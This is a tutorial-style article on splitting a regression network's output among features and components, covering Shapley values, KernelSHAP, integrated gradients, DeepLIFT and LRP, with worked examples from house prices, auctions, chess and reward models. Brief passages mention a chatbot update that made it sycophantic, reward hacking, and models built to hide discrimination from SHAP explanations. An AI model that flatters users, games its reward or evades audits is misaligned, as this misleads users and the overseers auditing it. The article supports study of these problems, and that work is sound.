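# Attributing the Scalar Output of a Regression Network to Features and Components

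## Scalar outputs and what it means to split them

A regression network is a neural network that takes an input, such as a list of facts about a house, and returns one number, such as a price. In symbols, it is a function f that maps an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) to a real number f(x), a scalar. Attribution means dividing that number into signed shares, one for each input feature or for each internal part of the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods for input features and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For instance, every method needs a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent.

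House valuation shows why people would want to split a model's output. The assessor's office of Cook County, which includes Chicago, estimates the values of over a million homes. Its model is a large collection of decision trees rather than a neural network, but either kind of model gives the homeowner only a number. Chi Hack Night (2025), a Chicago civic-technology group, wrote in an event announcement that statisticians can discuss such a model in terms of tree depth, while most people want to know which sales and characteristics went into the value of their own home. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Does location really matter* describes the office's response, a report that gives homeowners the five most significant sales and details such as square footage, age, school district and flood risk. An attribution would also have to assign an amount of money to each item.

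It matters that the amounts are in money. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that people who explain a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) often settle for a heat map or a ranking, because the underlying score means nothing to the user. A price or an energy has a unit, and with a suitable method the shares are in the same unit.

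A reward model is a network that scores a response to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. To build one, they usually take a language model, add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one score, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. Under the standard formula, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero and a single score is close to meaningless on its own. *RewardExplainer* (2026) shows one pair of answers with scores of 3.609 and −3.125. A developer would want an explanation of the gap of 6.734, which corresponds under the formula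 to a preference probability of about 99.9%.

The stakes are higher for a reward model than for a single house. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls it the most safety-critical component of the training pipeline, since a chatbot optimised against wrong preferences inherits and often amplifies them. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A total score can hide such a shift, which a breakdown of the total might have exposed.

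### The linear case

For one class of models the division is nearly automatic. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Now choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the features being absent or ordinary, and subtract its output:

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + w₂(x₂ − x′₂) + … + w_d(x_d − x′_d)

The constant b cancels, and each remaining term involves only one feature, so the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Letzgus and colleagues use the special case where the baseline's output is zero, so the contributions add up to f(x).

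Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands of dollars, as 2 × area − 1.5 × age + 20 × garage + 30. It predicts 260 for a 20-year-old house of 120 square metres with a garage. A typical house in the district is 30 years old and has 100 square metres and a garage, so its predicted price is 205.

| Feature | Weight | This house | Typical house | Contribution against the typical house | Contribution against all zeros |
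|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (m²) | 2 | 120 | 100 | +40 | +240 |
| Age (years) | −1.5 | 20 | 30 | +15 | −30 |
| Garage (1 = yes) | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +20 |
| Sum | | | | +55 | +230 |

Both columns are correct. The first accounts for the difference 260 − 205, and the second for 260 − 30, where 30 is the model's output when every feature is zero. Age changes sign because the house is younger than its neighbours but older than a new building. We can't tell from the model which comparison the owner had in mind.

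The garage has the largest weight in the table but makes no contribution relative to the typical house. A weight is a sensitivity, the change in the output per unit of change in the feature. A contribution is the share of one particular output that goes to the feature. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes the two by their units, which are output per input for a sensitivity and output for an attribution. Changing the area from square metres to square feet lowers its weight from 2 to about 0.19 but leaves its contribution at 40, so a ranking of features by raw weight partly reflects the choice of units.

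The two rankings can be opposites. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, because it has the larger weight. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 comes from the first and 10,000 from the second.

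In nonlinear models, the slope of the function at the input replaces the weight, and the distinction still holds. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* uses the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). At X₁ = X₂ = 0, the slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the whole output of 1 comes from cos(X₂).

The literature uses the terms "local" and "global" attribution inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call the slope "local", because it describes tiny changes around the input, and the slope multiplied by the input "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the labels, calling the coefficient global and the coefficient times the feature value local.

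Both quantities describe the model, not the housing market. A contribution of +15 for age means that the model's output is 15 higher than it would be with the typical age. Whether buyers pay more for newer houses is a causal question, and answering it from the contribution requires further assumptions about how the data came about. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing contributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation.

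### Completeness

The contributions in the table sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output minus its reference value. This property is called completeness, or sometimes efficiency, conservation or summation-to-delta. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium that a model estimates from credit features. Without completeness, the attributions could leave part of the premium unexplained.

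Completeness is easy to satisfy, however, because any scores whose sum is not zero can be multiplied by a constant to give the required total. For the house above, invented scores of 1 for area, 2 for age and 8 for the garage, multiplied by 5, become 5, 10 and 40, which add up to 55. But this split attributes 40,000 dollars to a garage that both houses have. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, adding that such rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect the true contribution of each variable. A split that doesn't add up has left something out or counted something twice, but adding up doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

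### When features act together

In the linear case there was only one sensible split once the baseline was fixed. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) compares this situation to a company with independent divisions, whose total profit is the sum of the divisions' profits plus a base amount. The trouble starts when the features interact, and a product is enough to show it:

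Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). If we move the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, whichever we move first adds 0 and the other adds 6.

Both splits are complete, and so is an even split of 3 and 3, which the Shapley value gives by averaging over the two orders. The 6 exists only because both features are present, and the function does not determine how to divide it between them.

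*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) identifies exactly how much of an output's attribution is in dispute by using a "synergy function", which isolates what each group of features adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. In its example, F = a + bx₁² + c·sin(x₂) + dx₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros, a is the baseline output, bx₁² is due to x₁ alone, c·sin(x₂) is due to x₂ alone, and only dx₁x₂² must be divided between the features by some convention. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that fourteen methods all produce weighted sums of such separate and joint effects and differ only in the weights. It judges some of these weightings unreasonable.

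So we should expect methods to disagree, and in practice they disagree substantially. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Letzgus and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand and for which attribution methods give different results. A seller auctions an item, and the price is the higher of two bids. The first bidder offers 1,100 and the second 900, so the item sells for 1,100. The problem is to determine how much of that price is due to each bidder.

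Raising the first bid by one unit would raise the price by one unit, while raising the second would not change it. The second bid still matters, because without the first bidder the item would have sold for 900. Letzgus and colleagues give each bidder roughly half when they compare the price with zero, and give everything to the first when they compare it with a base price of 1,000, below which the seller would not sell. In their full set-up, each bid is a prediction from facts about the bidder, such as demographic features, so each bidder's share can be divided among those features.

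### Input features, components and learned features

The bids are input features. Attribution can also have targets inside the network, and Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the techniques are largely the same whichever target one picks. They distinguish attribution to input features, to internal components and to training examples. (The last asks how the data shaped the model in the first place, which is a separate subject.)

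A network of three units computes the auction price exactly. Write ReLU(z) for the operation that keeps z if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. Then, as Letzgus and colleagues show, for positive bids

price = ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For bids of 1,100 and 900, the three terms are 1,000, 100 and 0. These terms are a component attribution, in which the unit for the average bid contributes 1,000 and a unit for the difference contributes 100. This attribution is unambiguous because the network's last layer is linear, so the linear case applies. But the price also equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a network built that way splits the same 1,100 into 900 and 200. Many researchers want feature attributions to be identical for two networks that compute the same function, a requirement known as implementation invariance. Component attributions cannot meet this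 requirement and should not be expected to, because they describe how one particular network arrives at its output.

A reward model ends in the same kind of layer. Nadaf writes its score as r = w·h + b, where h is the final internal state, a vector of 4,096 numbers in one widely used model, and w is a fixed list of weights. Individual entries of h seldom mean anything to a reader, so there are two common ways to regroup them. The first splits h into a sum of vectors, each from a known layer, which gives every layer an exact share of r. The second uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites h as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. *IR³* (2026) proposes this second breakdown as an "auditing scorecard" for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend. The scorecard lists each active feature with its signed contribution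 to r. The features are more readable, but the SAE reproduces h only approximately, so their contributions add up to roughly r.

### Four meanings of "residual"

Some people ask for a "residual-style attribution" of an output. The phrase has no fixed meaning. Authors use "residual" for at least four quantities that have little to do with each other:

- The removal difference is the output with a feature minus the output without it. Take the garage away from the house above and the price drops from 260 to 240, a removal difference of 20.
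- The additive remainder is the part of a model's behaviour that no sum of separate contributions can express. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃: at the input (1, 1, 1) all features have a Shapley value of 1 in both models, and only the remainder reveals that x₂ and x₃ depend on each other in the second.
- A contribution to the residual stream is what one layer writes into the running vector that passes through a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. In a reward model, one attention layer might add a vector that raises the final score by 0.4.
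- The prediction residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. If the house sells for 275, the residual is 15.

This list is not exhaustive. *Shapley Based Residual Decomposition for Instance Analysis* (2023), for example, breaks residuals down by data instance instead of by feature. The most serious mix-up is probably between the last meaning in the list and ordinary attribution. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) describe a model that predicts a building's energy consumption from measurements such as outside temperature and humidity. When actual consumption differs sharply from the prediction, the operator wants to know which measurement is responsible, but the usual attribution methods divide up the prediction, not the difference.

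## Removing features: single differences and Shapley values

The most direct way to measure what a feature contributes is the removal difference:

f(x) − f(x without i)

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has a diagnostic tool that works this way. The engine evaluates a position with a neural network that returns one number, which the tool prints in units of pawns. A positive number means White is better. To value a piece, the tool removes it, runs the network again, subtracts the new evaluation from the original one and puts the piece back. It skips the kings because every chess position must include them.

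Tomasz Sobczyk, who added the tool, included a sample board in the change note. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the note. White's queen gets +12.4 and Black's knight −4.82. The black pawn on h4 gets +1.17, so the network rates White's position higher with that pawn than without it. Each value makes sense on its own, but the 23 values add up to about +16.2, while the network's evaluation of the position is only +1.54.

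The auction described earlier shows how such a mismatch can arise. The price is the higher of two bids, 1,100 and 900, and a bid of zero can stand for an absent bidder. Removing the first bidder lowers the price to 900, a difference of 200, while removing the second leaves it at 1,100, a difference of 0. The differences add up to only 200 of the 1,100 because the remaining bid still sets a price when the other is removed. For a product, the differences can add up to more than the output. If f = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), removing either feature reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the differences add up to 12.

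A removal difference measures how much the output would change without one feature. It is a share of the output only if the features act separately.

### The Shapley value

The removal difference treats each feature as the last to arrive, when all the others are already in place. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings that considers every order of arrival and averages the results. For the auction there are two orders:

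| Order of arrival | Added by the bid of 1,100 | Added by the bid of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 first | 1,100 | 0 |
| 900 first | 200 | 900 |
| Average | 650 | 450 |

The averages, 650 and 450, are the Shapley values, and they add up to the price.

For d features, write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

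where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies the formula to chess, using the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning as the output. In one position, White has two rooks against a black queen, and the engine rates it at 50%, the same as a board with only the kings. The paper gives the engine's rating for all eight combinations of the three pieces, so we can follow the calculation for the rook on e4. Adding this rook raises White's chance by 48.3 percentage points when only the kings are on the board, 26 when the queen is also there, 1.7 when the other rook is, and 21.7 when both are. The formula weights these increases by 1/3, 1/6,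 1/6 and 1/3, which gives about 28 points. The other rook also gets about 28 and the queen gets −56. These values add up to zero, which is the difference between the ratings of the full position and the bare kings. The plain removal differences for the three pieces add up to −5.7.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list as follows:

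- Efficiency, or completeness: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set have the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, the values are the sums of the values for each. The same goes for multiplying v by a constant.

All four axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value. If the bidder of 1,100 always arrives first, for example, the split is 1,100 and 0, and this rule satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Linearity is the hardest axiom to justify for networks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that describes linearity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning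 symmetry and dummy.

### Sampling and KernelSHAP

A model with d features has 2^d sets of features, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Finding v for a single set can require many runs of the network. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features, but some functions have shortcuts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and made Shapley values popular in machine learning, gives one for the maximum of several inputs. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of inputs, so it would handle an auction with hundreds of bidders.

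For most networks we have to estimate Shapley values. The simplest way is to add the features one at a time in a random order, record how much each changes the output, and average over many orders. Spinnato used sampling for boards with more pieces, with at most 10,000 altered boards per position and a tenth of a second of engine time for each.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_d that make the simple sum φ₀ + (the φ's of the features in S) as close as possible to v(S), across all sets S at once. It minimises the squared errors, with each set weighted by

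(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces φ₀ to equal v(no features) and the total to equal the output. With these weights, the best fit is exactly the Shapley values.

The auction is small enough to check by hand. The infinite weights fix the fit on the empty and full sets, leaving only the two single-bidder sets, which have equal weights. Setting φ₁ = 1,100 and φ₂ = 900 would fit both exactly, but their sum would exceed the required total of 1,100 by 900. Least squares subtracts half the excess from each, giving φ₁ = 650 and φ₂ = 450.

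The regression saves computation because the weights are uneven. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. KernelSHAP therefore samples sets in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs of the model than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. Aas and colleagues point out that most of the matrix algebra depends only on which sets were sampled, so it can be done once and reused for any number of predictions.

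### What it means for a feature to be absent

Removing something has been easy in the examples so far. A missing bidder bids zero, and a chess piece can be taken off the board, although some of the resulting positions are illegal. (Spinnato tries switching the side to move and, if that fails, scores the position as a draw.) But a house always has an area, and the network requires a number for every input, so we have to choose what number to use for a removed feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, this choice, which defines v, is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

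One option is to copy the missing values from a fixed baseline, as in the auction. When no single baseline stands out, most methods average over data, and they do it in one of two ways:

- Interventional: keep the known features and draw the others from the data without regard to the known ones. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional: draw the others only from cases that match the known features, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

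Suppose we know only that a flat is 30 square metres. The interventional version fills in the number of bedrooms from any home in the data, including one with six bedrooms. The conditional version fills it in from other flats of that size. The interventional version is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie.

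*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values are the average of the fixed-baseline values computed for each baseline in the dataset. The interventional version can draw the absent features together, which keeps their dependence on one another, or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example f = x₁ × x₂, where the two binary features are always equal and are 1 half the time. Averaging over real cases gives a reference value of 0.5, while drawing each feature separately gives 0.25, so the two sets of attributions have different totals.

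The interventional and conditional versions agree when all the features are independent. To see how they differ otherwise, take

f = x₁ + 3x₂

at the input (1, 1). Let both features follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation a. If we know that one of them is 1, the expected value of the other is then a.

| Known features | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
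| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 + 3a |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 + a |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The interventional Shapley values are 1 and 3, the same as in the linear case of the first section. For the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 + 3a when it comes first and 4 − (3 + a) = 1 − a when it comes second, for an average of 1 + a. The corresponding contributions of x₂ are 3 + a and 3 − 3a, which average to 3 − a. With a correlation of a = 0.9, the two features get nearly equal values, 1.9 and 2.1, although the weight of x₂ is three times that of x₁.

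If we remove x₁ from the formula, leaving f = 3x₂, the interventional value of x₁ is 0, but its conditional value is 1.5a because knowing x₁ still helps predict x₂.

### The case for interventional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to calculate them. KernelSHAP therefore computes interventional values, even though SHAP's definition uses conditional ones. Some researchers have tried to approximate the conditional values more accurately, while others think it was a mistake to define SHAP with them.

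In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) belong to the second camp. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the program. Area and bedrooms depend on each other in real houses, but anyone can enter any combination into the program, and those inputs cause its output. Setting one input is therefore an intervention that leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and computing its effect requires no knowledge of how housing works. Their example is f = x₁, where a binary x₂ always equals x₁ and each value occurs half the time. At (1, 1), conditional Shapley values divide the difference from the average equally, giving 1/4 to each feature, although x₂ does not appear in the function.

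Sundararajan and Najmi object that the uniqueness theorem does not support SHAP as a whole. The theorem shows that each v has one Shapley value, but v can be defined in many ways, and the axioms apply to v rather than to the network. A feature can be a dummy for the network without being a dummy for the conditional v. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three features, yet the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness review, such a result could suggest that a model relies on a feature its developers deliberately left out.

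They also found that estimating these attributions from data can fail. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact feature values, conditioning on any one feature leaves a sample of one. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so all ten features end up with equal shares, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. The flaw is in the estimate, not in the definition, but users see only the estimate. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a value must be to count as a match.

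### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues say that v(S) should be the best guess at the output for someone who knows only the features in S. With squared error, this is the conditional expectation. They extend KernelSHAP with several ways of estimating it, such as fitting a normal distribution to the data or giving more weight to training cases that resemble the one being explained. On simulated data with three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP did worse than all the new methods once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

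That comparison uses conditional Shapley values as the ground truth. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models and got the opposite result, but their ground truth was weight × (value − mean), which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. Each group measured how well the methods reproduce its own definition, so we can't use either result to choose between the definitions.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case against interventional values, which require running the network on inputs spliced together from different examples. With images of handwritten digits, the splices are speckled patterns that don't look like any digit. The network wasn't trained on such inputs and may return anything for them, but the attributions are computed partly from these outputs.

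Their clearest demonstration uses synthetic data with 20 features. In 99% of cases all the features follow a common signal, and in the remaining 1% the first five features go against it. A detector learned to identify the unusual cases with perfect accuracy. A good explanation of an unusual case should give its five largest values to those five features. Interventional explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The splicing itself had created unusual inputs. The right answer here comes from how the data were made and is independent of both formulas, although whether a case is unusual inherently depends on how features go together in the data.

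Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. They take this as evidence that interventional values can hide a bias. When other features carry the same information as sex, a network can stop using the sex input and still treat men and women as differently as before.

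Janzing and colleagues could accept every number in this experiment, because the second network hardly uses the input for sex and zero correctly describes that input's effect. Whether the predictions differ between men and women is a separate question, which can be answered by comparing them. In a further experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features, and found that conditional values closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. This is useful to know about a dataset, but it also suggests that conditional values depend less on how a particular network works.

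### No version without a cost

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They illustrate the interventional problem with a model whose features are X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁X₂. Replacing X₃ alone almost always breaks this equation, which produces a kind of input that was absent from the model's training data. They also describe an attack in which other researchers built models that discriminate on real data but not on the spliced inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

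Conditional values have a different weakness: they depend on which features are listed. In the earlier example, f = x₁ + 3x₂ with a correlation of 0.6, the conditional values are 1.6 and 2.4. If the dataset also has a third column that is an exact copy of x₂ and that the network does not use, the formula of Kumar and colleagues for duplicate features gives 1.2 to x₁ and 1.4 to each copy. The value for x₁ falls by a quarter, although the network and its output are unchanged. Two auditors who disagree about whether to include a redundant column would therefore report different results for the same model. The interventional values stay at 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, and the unused copy gets 0.

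Conditional Shapley values also require a model of conditional expectations, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts as a disadvantage. If that model is wrong, its errors carry over into the explanation of the network. The paper describes the debate over when to use each version as ongoing.

It may be possible to report both values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the conditional value into the interventional value and a part due to dependence between features. In the example, x₁ would get 1 plus a, and x₂ would get 3 minus a. A reader can then see how much of each number comes from the network and how much from the data. The split has the drawbacks of both versions, since calculating it requires both spliced inputs and a model of the data. If only one number can be reported,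 the interventional value seems the better default for dividing a network's output, because it never credits an input that the network does not use. Whoever reports it should check how strange the spliced inputs are.

### Problems that remain with independent features

Independent features make the two versions identical, but they do not make Shapley values easy to interpret. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that all have a mean of zero. Unless every feature is known, the expected product is zero, so each feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one of them is 0.1 and another is 50. (Shapley residuals can flag cases like this.)

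A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the output. Suppose f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2, but any change in x would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent and still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

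The sharpest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. In one version of it, a model has two binary features, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 1). When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ decides the result and x₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 0 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know only x₁, 2 if we know only x₂, and 1 if we know both. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of +2 and 0, which is 1, so the whole output is attributed to the irrelevant feature.

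Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in regression models with continuous outputs. Smoothness does not prevent it, since their examples include models whose slope is bounded and models that are differentiable as many times as desired. The proofs establish that such models exist, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

The formula works correctly in this example. While x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ is 1 rules out the output of −5, and x₂ gets credit for that. Létoffé and colleagues want an explanation to identify the features that are enough to determine the output, which is a different task from averaging changes in an expectation. The plain removal differences at this input, with absent features averaged out in the same way, are −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They identify the feature that determines the output, although they do not add up to it.

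## Gradients and backward propagation

Shapley values take a lot of computation because they use only the network's outputs, evaluated on one altered input at a time. If we have access to the network's internals, we can also use its gradients and layers to compute contributions for thousands of features in a few passes.

### Gradient times input

In a linear model with a baseline of zero, the contribution of a feature is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same formula to a network, with the slope of the output at the current input in place of the weight:

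Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives the slopes for all features in one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. To use a baseline other than zero, we multiply the slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead of xᵢ.

In the auction, the slope is 1 for the bid of 1,100 and 0 for the bid of 900, so the contributions are 1,100 and 0.

These add up to the price, but only because the price doubles when both bids double. Every ReLU network without biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs) scales in this way, and gradient times input is complete for such networks. With biases it can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input:

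f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation.

Removal differences can have the same problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network that adds two inputs but caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are 0, and removing either input leaves the output at 1.

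Gradient times input can also overstate an input's contribution. Another of their examples is a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). The method assigns x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output at the second point is only 0.1. The bias accounts for the difference of −10.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids saturation by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

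IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

In the saturation example, the output has a slope of 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, so the contribution of x is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output.

IG is complete for every baseline. To prove it, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the line. Then

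g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ by the chain rule, and therefore
Σ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined, but these don't affect the integral.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and each point requires one gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. In the saturation example, ten evenly spaced points give 0.8 instead of 1, and a hundred give 0.98, assuming that the software sets the slope at the kink to 0, as is usual. If the contributions do not add up to the change in output, more points are needed. Shapley sampling is much slower for large inputs. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single order of arrival takes 10,000 runs of the network.

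The same formula works for neurons inside the network. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used IG with only ten points per image to compute the contributions of hidden neurons in an image classifier to one output score, for 50,000 images. They describe the hidden-neuron version of gradient times input as prone to noisy fluctuations.

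For the auction, the baseline is two bids of zero. Both bids then grow in proportion, and the first stays higher throughout. The slope is 1 for the first bid and 0 for the second at every point, so IG attributes 1,100 to the first bidder and 0 to the second.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains the difference from a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. The network runs once on the baseline and once on the input, and the software records how much every neuron changed. It then works backward from the output. Linear layers are easy, because each input's share of a change is its weight times its own change. For a nonlinearity whose input goes from z′ to z and whose output goes from y′ to y, the "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with a multiplier:

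m = (y − y′) / (z − z′)

To get a feature's contribution, we multiply the weights and multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, add up the products, and multiply the sum by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

In the saturation example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. Both weights on the path are −1, so the multiplier for the whole path is −1 × ½ × −1 = ½ and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This agrees with IG, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well.

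The Rescale rule also gives 1,100 and 0 for the auction. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this kind of answer as misleading. In their example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, the rule gives all the credit to one input and hides the fact that both matter.

Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input and gives each its Shapley value. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the two bids, the positive part, 1,100, adds 1,100 if it comes first and 200 if second, an average of 650. The negative part, −900, adds 0 if it comes first and −900 if second, an average of −450. Applying the rule to every neuron in the auction network gives the bidders 650 and 450, which are exactly their Shapley values. In larger networks the match is approximate. Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer Rescale for neurons whose inputs are just noise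 until they reach a threshold, because RevealCancel can give credit to the noise.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself instead of a difference from a chosen baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The output neuron starts with a "relevance" of f(x). Each neuron k then passes its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

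Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ, where zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

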